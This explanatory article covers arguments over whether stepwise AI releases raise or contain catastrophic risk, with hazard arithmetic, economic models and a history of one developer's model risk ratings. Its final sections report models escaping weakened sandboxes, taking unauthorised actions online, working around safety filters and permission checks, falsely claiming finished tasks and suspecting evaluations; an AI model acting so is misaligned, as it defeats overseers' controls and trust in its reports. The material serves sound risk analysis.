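# Incremental-progress arguments about AI risk

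## What incremental arguments about AI risk claim

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the model's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026).

AI systems become more capable in steps, and people usually judge each new system against the one before it. Incremental-progress arguments about AI risk are about what follows from a long series of these judgements. Some people conclude that every step adds a little danger and that the trend has to stop. Others conclude that small steps are the safe way forward, because people can check each one before they take the next. Both sides can accept the same history of models and even the same risk ratings, so pointing to any one release rarely settles the dispute.

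### Models, steps and risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Each company trains a model, tests it, deploys it and starts on a better one. By mid-2025, companies were announcing improvements nearly every week, as Newman, Raman and colleagues noted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025).

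A step is a move from one system to a more capable one, and it need not be public. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally for coding, data generation and other tasks, then gave access to a small set of customers without releasing it generally. Steps also vary in size. Anthropic judged the step up from its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be larger than the steps between earlier releases.

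People on both sides worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or worse. A terrorist might use a model to help make a biological weapon. A model might also do damage that nobody asked for, which was the subject of Anthropic's April report. Anthropic examined six ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting weaknesses in software for a later model to exploit, and copying itself to an outside server. The company's main question was whether Mythos Preview might make a disaster caused by a stronger successor more likely.

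Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is the amount a system adds compared with a baseline the assessor chooses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including the models of 2023 and a company's own previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 2 in 1,000 with the AI of 2023 and 5 in 1,000 with last year's best model, and is 6 in 1,000 with the new one. The absolute risk is then 6 in 1,000, and the marginal risk is 1 in 1,000 compared with last year's model or 4 in 1,000 compared with the AI of 2023. A baseline can be fixed, like 2023 in this example, or it can move forward as new models appear.

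Companies rely on marginal risk partly because it is easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, and Williams and colleagues point out that there is little evidence for estimating total risk. A comparison between two models can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute risk of either. Anthropic made claims about both marginal and total risk for Mythos Preview. It said that its own systems add "very low" risk to that from other developers' systems, and that the risk from the whole industry would also be "very low" if every developer had similar models and practices.

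A mitigation is any measure that reduces the risk of a system, such as filtering dangerous requests, monitoring what a model does, protecting it against theft, or limiting who may use it. Companies commonly combine several. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose "High" risk and meant to limit the danger with layers of safeguards. Whether a more capable model is riskier therefore depends on the mitigations the company applies.

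Many large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to applying stronger mitigations or halting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sorts dangerous abilities into categories and marks "High" and "Critical" levels in each. Some of these commitments are now backed by law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

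### The escalation argument

The case against the trend has five parts, and different writers supply different ones.

1. Each step is more dangerous than the last.
2. Each step looks acceptable when people compare it with the one before.
3. No step stands out as the place to stop.
4. Enough such steps reach a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at once.
5. So policy should judge the sequence and not the single step.

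Premise 1 is a stronger claim than that newer models can do more. Useful abilities are often dangerous too: a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and one that works unsupervised for hours has more time to go wrong. But a company could in principle add mitigations as fast as it adds abilities, so risk rises only if mitigations lag. The argument can still hold if an occasional model is safer than the one before it, as long as risk rises overall.

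Whether a step looks acceptable depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Chen and Alaga warn that if developers shift to a baseline that already includes the riskiest models available, each new model can look acceptable on its own. This may lead to what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called "risk creep", in which total risk grows through increases that each look small. A company that splits the same progress into twice as many releases also roughly halves the increase it has to defend each time.

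Risk can also increase gradually across companies. Williams and colleagues describe firms that each relax their mitigations a little because a rival's are weaker. Each firm may reasonably regard the risk it adds as small, even though the total can be large.

These arguments claim that no step stands out. Neighbouring models may be so alike that any line between them looks arbitrary, or there may be a real line that nobody can see. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, describes the second case in *Stop AI Now* (2026). He compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff, and borrows from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the image of a fog bank that hides where the edge is, or whether there is one. He adds that the train's brakes are wearing out, meaning that stopping gets harder every day as the companies get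 richer, builders finish more data centres and society comes to depend more on AI.

Premise 4 is partly about risk and partly about consent. In the invented figures, the newest model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, and another forty-four steps of that size would bring the total to 50 in 1,000, or one in twenty. A public that accepted each step might well have refused the whole increase if someone had proposed it in 2023. In the escalation argument, that refusal is the judgement that counts. Someone else could instead trust the later acceptance, reasoning that people had learned a lot by then.

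A government that judged the sequence of steps as a whole might halt it, but it might also cap total risk, limit how fast risk may rise, or require companies to measure against a fixed baseline. The conclusion is therefore weaker than "stop now", though Krueger does want that. In June 2025, Newman and colleagues thought that models had started to approach the companies' own thresholds. They asked for something closer to a decision about a single step, saying that society has to learn how to refuse a release.

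### The reassurance argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a clear example of the opposite argument, which starts from the same facts. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work), to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers could only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

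The reasoning is roughly that successive models are similar, so much of what people learn about one applies to the next. Real use exposes threats that laboratory tests miss. A fault found in a weaker system does less damage than it would in a stronger one, and developers can fix it before they go on. Schools, firms and governments also get time to adjust. On this view, many small steps are safer than a few large ones, and a long gap between releases followed by a large jump in capability would be worst.

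OpenAI calls the practice iterative deployment. Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at the company, explained the rationale to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in January 2026. The episode notes describe the approach as "at times, controversial" (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

These arguments do not guarantee that every step will be safe. OpenAI grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a model's risks might someday be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the model made but not the model itself.

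In this argument, small steps let people inspect a system and correct it, whereas in the escalation argument they hide the growth of risk. Both could be true, since developers might learn something from every model and still fall behind if ability grows faster than their skill at containing it. When discussing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

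### Objections to asking where AI is on a timeline

Both arguments raise questions about timing, namely how many steps remain before a gradually rising risk becomes intolerable and how long developers have to learn as they go. A timeline is a forecast of when AI with some dangerous or transformative level of ability will exist. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the word for how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects on the world, and he thinks the evidence is too limited to give a precise date.

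Forecasters often revise these dates. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Some critics think that discussing AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse when he spoke to Mills (2026) for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he complained that the subject crowds out everything else, including what governments should do about jobs. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody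 needs to wait for a possible future catastrophe to see the havoc. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus also considers bias, misinformation and disruption to jobs neglected, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, goes further and regards talk of existential risk as a highly convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She was writing just after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had joined calls for a slowdown. The timing made her suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing then. Her charge does not depend on whether the executives believe their warnings. Dividing public attention more fairly would address Mollick's complaint, but probably not hers.

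A different objection comes from people who take the catastrophe seriously and want to halt the trend. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), the leader of PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, argues that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that it is time to work on solutions. A pause makes sense under both fast and slow forecasts, so a new date seldom changes what anyone should do. Constantly revising forecasts can even do harm, because people drop projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for quicker ones that turn out worse.

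Krueger's fog analogy leads to a similar conclusion. If nobody can tell which step is the last safe one, a forecast of the date won't help them identify it, and stopping also takes time. In *Stop AI Now*, he expects that the US government would first have to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other powers, and then bring in the rest of the world. He would rather they start before anyone can see the danger.

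## How the risks of successive steps add up

The escalation argument starts from the premise that each step is more dangerous than the last. This premise can mean several things, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Level, increase and hazard

Someone who says that risk grows with every step might mean that the level of risk is higher after each step. They might instead mean that each step raises the level by more than the previous step did. Or they might mean that each step has a higher hazard than the previous one, where a step's hazard is the chance that it causes the catastrophe, given that earlier steps did not.

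Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% while a company's first system is in use, 3% with its second, 4% with its third and 4.5% with its fourth. The increases are 2 points, then 1 point, then half a point. A critic can truthfully say that every system has been riskier than the one before, and the company can truthfully reply that it is adding less risk each time.

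Neither set of figures determines the hazard of each move. The move to the fourth system adds the least to the yearly risk, but it could still be the most dangerous of the three if, for example, the company switched to a new training method and nobody could predict how the system would behave in its first week of testing. If that week passes safely, the hazard of the move is over, but the yearly 4.5% risk remains for as long as people use the system.

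Rising levels of risk are not enough to establish the escalation argument's conclusion. If the increases in this example kept halving, the annual risk would approach 5% but never exceed it, however many systems the company built. Someone who accepted a 5% annual risk would have no reason to object to the sequence. But twenty years at 5% would give about a 64% chance of catastrophe, so how long the world stays at each level matters as well as how high the level is.

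### The risk of staying and the risk of moving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. For example, an asteroid strike is more likely over a century than over a decade. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition does.

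The economist Li Gan applies this to frontier AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the paper, the state risk is that a deployed model acts against its developers' intentions, which it has more chances to do the longer it is in use. The step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan assumes that the step risk depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

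On these assumptions, going slowly can increase the total risk. Suppose there are ten steps with a hazard of 0.5% each, and each new system carries a state risk of 0.1% a month (both figures are invented). If each system is the newest for three months, the total chance of catastrophe is a little under 8%. If each is the newest for six months, it is a little over 10%, because the world is exposed to the state risk for thirty more months. Slowing down lowers the total only if people use the extra months to make the systems or the steps safer. A complete pause stops the step risk while it lasts. The state risk of the existing systems continues, though it falls if safety research goes on, as Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

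In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend the point about state risk. If the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, then moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This lowers the total risk as long as much safer levels lie ahead. If no safe level lies ahead, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 level of technology. Yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which halting technological development is perfectly safe, because some risky technologies already exist.

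Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result changes if each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette. The timing of the experiments then makes no difference, and only skipping some of them lowers the risk. The result also assumes that defences speed up along with dangerous technology. They give an example in which the technology speeds up but safety measures stay on their original schedule, and this acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. The example resembles the concern in the escalation argument that mitigations will lag behind ability.

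Bostrom now rejects the roulette comparison for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die without some great advance in medicine, so waiting is also very dangerous for them. Under many assumptions, he favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone who also gives weight to all the people who might live later would probably accept a longer wait for a smaller chance of extinction.

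### Multiplying the chances of survival

To find the total risk of a sequence, it is easiest to work out the chance of getting through it. If the first step has hazard h₁, the chance of surviving it is 1 − h₁. The second step happens only in the cases where the first went well, and people survive it in a fraction 1 − h₂ of those. The chance of surviving both is therefore (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), and for n steps it is

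chance of surviving n steps = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If each of twenty independent steps carries a hazard of 0.5% (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all of them without catastrophe is 0.995^20, or about 0.905. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 9.5%. (Adding the hazards gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts some catastrophes twice.) The steps are all equally dangerous, but the total risk still grows with each one and passes 50% at the 139th. The escalation argument therefore does not need its first premise in the strict sense, since a constant hazard is enough.

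A long series of steps need not end in catastrophe if the hazard falls quickly enough. If the first step has a hazard of 0.5% and each later step has half the hazard of the one before, the total risk stays below 1% no matter how many steps follow. For risk that accumulates over time, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. If the hazard falls toward zero too slowly, that area is infinite and catastrophe eventually happens.

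When risk builds up month by month, economists usually add the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a chance of about 11%. This is the same product as before, with very small steps.

Treating the steps as independent, with the same hazard each time, assumes that surviving one step gives no evidence about the risk of the next. If the risks have a common cause, the product formula still holds, provided that each hazard takes into account that the earlier steps went well, but the hazards change from step to step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI development is dangerous in a way that gives every step a 5% hazard, and a 90% chance that no step is dangerous. The first step then has a hazard of 0.5%, the same as before. Each safe step is some evidence that development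 is harmless, so by the twentieth step the hazard has fallen to about 0.2%. The total risk over all twenty steps is 6.4%, compared with 9.5% for independent steps.

The arithmetic also shows a weakness in rules that apply to each step separately. For example, a regulator might forbid any step that raises the yearly risk by more than one percentage point. This rule would block a single 4-point step from 1% to 5%, but it would allow eight half-point steps that end at the same 5%. If the 4% and the 0.5% are hazards instead, splitting the step still barely reduces the risk, since eight steps at 0.5% give a total of 3.9%.

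Such a rule might still do some good, because it makes a developer stop seven times over the eight steps, and the developer might find a reason at one of those stops to go no further. But a company that takes the steps in quick succession without learning from them gets none of this benefit.

### What a safe step teaches

How much people learn from a safe step depends on what they think the danger is like. Suppose that a catastrophe is waiting at one of the next ten steps, that it is equally likely to be at any of them, and that nobody can see which. At the outset, the chance that it is at any particular step is 10%. After k − 1 safe steps, 11 − k possible places remain, and they are still equally likely. The hazard of step k is therefore

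1/(11 − k).

If exactly one of ten steps is fatal and each is equally likely to be it, the risk for people who have survived the earlier steps is 10% at the first step, 20% at the sixth and 50% at the ninth. If they survive nine steps, the tenth is certain to be fatal. The danger itself stays the same throughout, but each safe step rules out one possibility, so each remaining step is more likely to be the fatal one.

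Now suppose instead that every step carries the same risk q, and that nobody knows what q is. A person with no idea at all might begin by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of k − 1 safe steps in a row is (1 − q)^(k − 1), so a safe record counts against high values of q. The hazard of step k is the average of q, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

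∫ q(1 − q)^(k − 1) dq ÷ ∫ (1 − q)^(k − 1) dq = [1/(k(k + 1))] ÷ [1/k] = 1/(k + 1).

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The calculation is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. The hazard starts at 50% and falls with every safe step, reaching about 9% at the tenth step.

| Step | Hazard if one of ten steps hides the danger | Hazard if every step has the same unknown risk |
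|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 20% | 14% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% |

Two people can therefore watch the same eight safe steps and draw opposite conclusions about the ninth. The escalation and reassurance arguments differ largely over which of two assumptions fits AI. In the escalation argument, each increase in capability is untested, so a safe record shows only that the levels already reached were safe. In the reassurance argument, a new system is similar enough to earlier ones that releasing it is roughly another trial of the same thing. Companies rely on this second assumption when they cite a safe predecessor.

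The same picture may not fit every risk. The chance that a usage filter fails may be much the same from one release to the next, so a good record with filters is evidence about the next release. An ability that no earlier system had, such as escaping from a company's computers and surviving outside, looks more like a point that successive releases get closer to. An unusually large step, like the one to Mythos Preview, is also harder to treat as one more trial of the same kind.

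Both sets of numbers also depend on people's starting assumptions. If there is an even chance that no danger point exists, and the other half of the probability is spread equally over the ten steps, then the hazard of step k is 1/(21 − k), which rises only from 5% at the first step to 9.1% at the tenth. Laplace's rule gives the same figure for the tenth step, so two people could agree about how dangerous that step is while one believes that the danger has been rising and the other believes that it has been falling.

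Under Laplace's rule, the hazard at each step falls as safe steps accumulate, but too slowly for the total risk to stay small. Someone who starts from a uniform prior should expect only a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the first ten steps safely. Even after nine safe steps, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the next ten is 50%. A uniform prior also implies a 50% risk at the first step. Most people would start with a far lower estimate, but they then learn much less from a safe record. If a person's prior puts the hazard at 1/100 for the first step, 1/101 for the second and so on, nine safe steps lower it only from 1% to about 0.92%.

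### When to stop

Whether to take a step depends on its hazard and on what could be gained or lost. Suppose, for illustration, that a step brings a benefit of 1 whatever happens, and that a catastrophe brings a loss of 5 and ends the sequence. A step with hazard h then has an expected value of 1 − 5h, which is positive when h is below 20%.

If the danger is hidden at one of ten steps, the hazard rises from 10% at the first step to about 17% at the fifth, so a person following this rule takes all five. At the sixth step the hazard is exactly 20%, and it makes no difference whether the person takes it. At the seventh it is 25%, so the person stops. Looking further ahead doesn't change the decision, because the hazard is even higher at every later step.

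This policy accepts a 50% chance of catastrophe over the five steps because the assumed loss is very mild for a catastrophe, only five times the benefit of a single step. If the loss were 50 times that benefit, the cutoff would fall to 2%, and nobody should take even the first step. People who argue about when to stop may be disagreeing about the size of the loss and the benefit as much as about the hazard.

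If every step has the same unknown risk, the rule gives quite different results. The first hazard of 50% is far above the cutoff, so a cautious person never starts and never finds out whether the steps were safe. Someone who starts after three safe steps faces a hazard of 20% at the fourth and less at every later one, so once past that point they have no reason to stop. Planning ahead can justify even the bad early gambles, but with these numbers the plan must cover about eighty steps for the later benefits to make up for them.

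### Learning while moving

Economists studied a version of the danger-point problem before AI made it topical, because warming might trigger an irreversible change at some unknown temperature. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, built the problem into a standard model of the economy and the climate. They assume the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit, which is 4.27°C of warming since 1900 in their main case. If the world reaches a new temperature without crossing the threshold, the policymaker knows that the threshold is higher. By their formula, the next tenth of a degree has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold when warming stands at 1°C, and about an 8% chance at 3°C.

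This policymaker learns by taking steps, and what they learn makes them more careful. In the strongest case, where crossing the threshold doubles the warming a given amount of carbon dioxide eventually causes, the best policy limits peak warming to 2.8°C rather than the 3.3°C it would otherwise reach. Lemoine and Traeger (2014) report in *Watch Your Step*, the published version, that the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by a growing amount over time.

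They also studied how easily the policymaker can stop. If temperature responded at once to emissions, it would eventually be best to hold it for a long time at the highest level already shown to be safe. In reality, the world keeps warming after emissions fall, so a policymaker who waits until temperature reaches that level has already committed the world to exceeding it. The AI equivalent of holding temperature at that level would be to keep using the best system that has proved safe and build nothing stronger. That works if developers can stop there. Krueger's image of a train whose brakes are wearing out implies that they can't stop quickly.

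Lemoine and Traeger's policymaker knows when the threshold has been crossed. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) consider environmental dangers where the crossing goes unnoticed and only raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Survival is then some evidence that the threshold is still ahead, and the evidence is stronger if the risky actions took place long ago. Years of safety suggest that the threshold hasn't been crossed if pollution built up early and then stayed level, but they are almost no evidence if most of the build-up is recent.

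To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that the latest AI system has crossed such a line, and that crossing it brings a 5% monthly chance of catastrophe. After two months without a catastrophe, the chance that the system crossed the line is still 47%. After five years without one, it is about 4%. A developer that releases a stronger system every few months would never observe any of them for five years before releasing the next. Guillouet and Martimort also find that once a decision-maker is almost sure they have crossed the line, it becomes rational to stop holding back, because caution no longer protects anything.

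### Weighing growth against risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the best-known economic model of AI risk, assumes that no one learns more about the risk over time. Advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant, known chance of ending humanity each year it is used. In the model, society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

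With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes worth more relative to extra spending, and society should stop when that value has risen from 6 to 10. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold, and society has accepted a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is already 12% at the start, so society should stop at once.

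Jones calls the two hazard figures "completely made up", and doubling one of them changes the answer from forty years of use to none. The result is just as sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value faster (a risk aversion of 2, rather than the 1 that corresponds to logarithmic utility), a 1% hazard justifies only 4.5 years of use and a total risk of 4%. However, Jones finds that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, because the added years of life compensate for the risk.

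Society stops in this model because it has become rich. The hazard never changes, so the model leaves out the escalation argument's claim that danger grows with ability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) partly includes that claim by letting the yearly risk of extinction rise as AI speeds up growth. When risk aversion is above 1, the best policy again tolerates very little extinction risk, however much extra growth AI brings.

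In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns over time how harmful a new technology is. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt new technology at the wrong pace.

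This differs from the reassurance argument in how the learning happens. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people find out about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where knowledge comes with time. They class Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting. OpenAI's iterative deployment relies mostly on learning by doing. Learning by doing risks scaling up something harmful that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Neither can fully replace the other, because some side effects may appear only once a technology is widespread and has been around for a while.

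Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator caps how fast a firm may scale up and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The proof assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is and may know more than the regulator. It doesn't give a level for the cap. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Someone who believes that the danger begins at some unknown point could accept all of that and still think the next step is riskier than the last.

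Waiting can also give people time to build protection. Gan illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month rush from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. (Gan notes that other estimates are much lower, with medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.) In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the start therefore adds little state risk, about 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, while the safety research done in that year cuts the hazard of the remaining period from 1.386 to 0.493. The total hazard is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

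Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the pause match the AI Futures Project's estimate of 40% under strict regulation, so the drop from 75% to 40% isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. The match requires each month of research to remove about 8% of all later hazard, and as Gan says, nobody has measured the real figure.

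## Whether each new model has been riskier than the last

One way to test the escalation argument's first premise is to compare a company's risk ratings of its own successive models. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published ratings of misalignment risk, which is roughly the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions and makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Date | Model | Misalignment risk |
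|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All current models, including Mythos 5 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

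The rating got worse in April and again in August. Only the April increase was about a new model, so the two increases seem to give the premise less than modest support.

### The reasons behind the ratings

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) began the series with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4 as of summer 2025. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and endorsed its risk rating, but both had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence for it.

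Claude Opus 4.6 got the same grade in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*. Testers found no sign of dangerous goals, and the company thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide any. Anthropic also relied on the model's similarity to its predecessor and on its limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace.

Mythos Preview got a worse risk grade even though Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released and had improved its monitoring. The model was much more capable than Opus 4.6, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting around restrictions. People also used it with less supervision. While developing it, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model but said the same level of rigour would not be good enough for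 more capable ones.

The April report on Mythos Preview also used a narrower definition of risk, excluding the innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations that the Opus 4.6 report had counted. A narrower definition should lower a rating if nothing else changes, so the increase in April may have been larger than the wording implies.

Anthropic (2026) initially described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, the document that reports a new model's test results, but as "very low" in the body. On 25 June it corrected the summary to "very low".

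Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

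Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the company had disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate test in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

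The incidents also raised doubts about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, which is a large part of its case for low risk. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice the three July incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. By his count, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in those tests.

Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5 therefore rose from "very low" in June to "low" in August, although the model had not changed. Anthropic had become less sure about it. The incidents were evidence, though The Next Web attributes the increase to uncertainty rather than new evidence. Greater uncertainty can also be a good reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The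 average risk is about 1.1 in 1,000. If an incident shifts those chances to 80% and 20%, the average nearly doubles to about 2.1 in 1,000, although 1 in 10,000 is still the most likely figure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 kept the rating at "low" in September, citing the same uncertainty. Mythos 5.2 also received a "low" rating in November, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

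### How a better-behaved model can be riskier

In its April report, Anthropic estimated two things separately: how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's mitigations. Risk also depends on how much people use the model, because each important task is another opportunity. A rough formula is

expected number of successful harmful acts = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

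Suppose a company uses a model for 10,000 sensitive tasks a year, the model attempts serious harm in 1 task out of 100,000, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds (all of these numbers are invented). The expected number of successful attempts is 0.001 a year. The next model attempts harm half as often, but the company uses it for 30,000 tasks a year, and 2 attempts in 100 succeed because the model is more skilled. The expected number is now 0.003 a year, so the risk has tripled even though the model is better behaved. Anthropic thought roughly this had happened, on a smaller scale, with Mythos Preview.

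By the same formula, risk can fall while ability rises. If the company in this example improved its monitoring so that only 1 attempt in 200 succeeded, the expected number would drop to 0.00075, which is lower than for the first model.

The strongest evidence of improvement since then comes from a test of whether models stay within set limits. Testers put each model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and deliberately weakened the seal. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. At those rates, the newer model would have to face nearly thirteen times as many such situations to break the limits as often in total as the older one.

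This is a large improvement in tendency, made while ability was still rising. It is less clear how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Taking a file from outside a sandbox to finish a task is very different from sabotaging safety research, and a model could become less likely to do the first without becoming less likely to do the second. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not behave as well at other times.

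Other measures of behaviour have moved in both directions. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, its most aligned model to date on an automated audit. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, released that September, showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, and less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

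Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with the permission checks switched off. It did these things in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and always to finish a user's task. At a rate just under 0.01%, ten million outputs would still include nearly a thousand cases.

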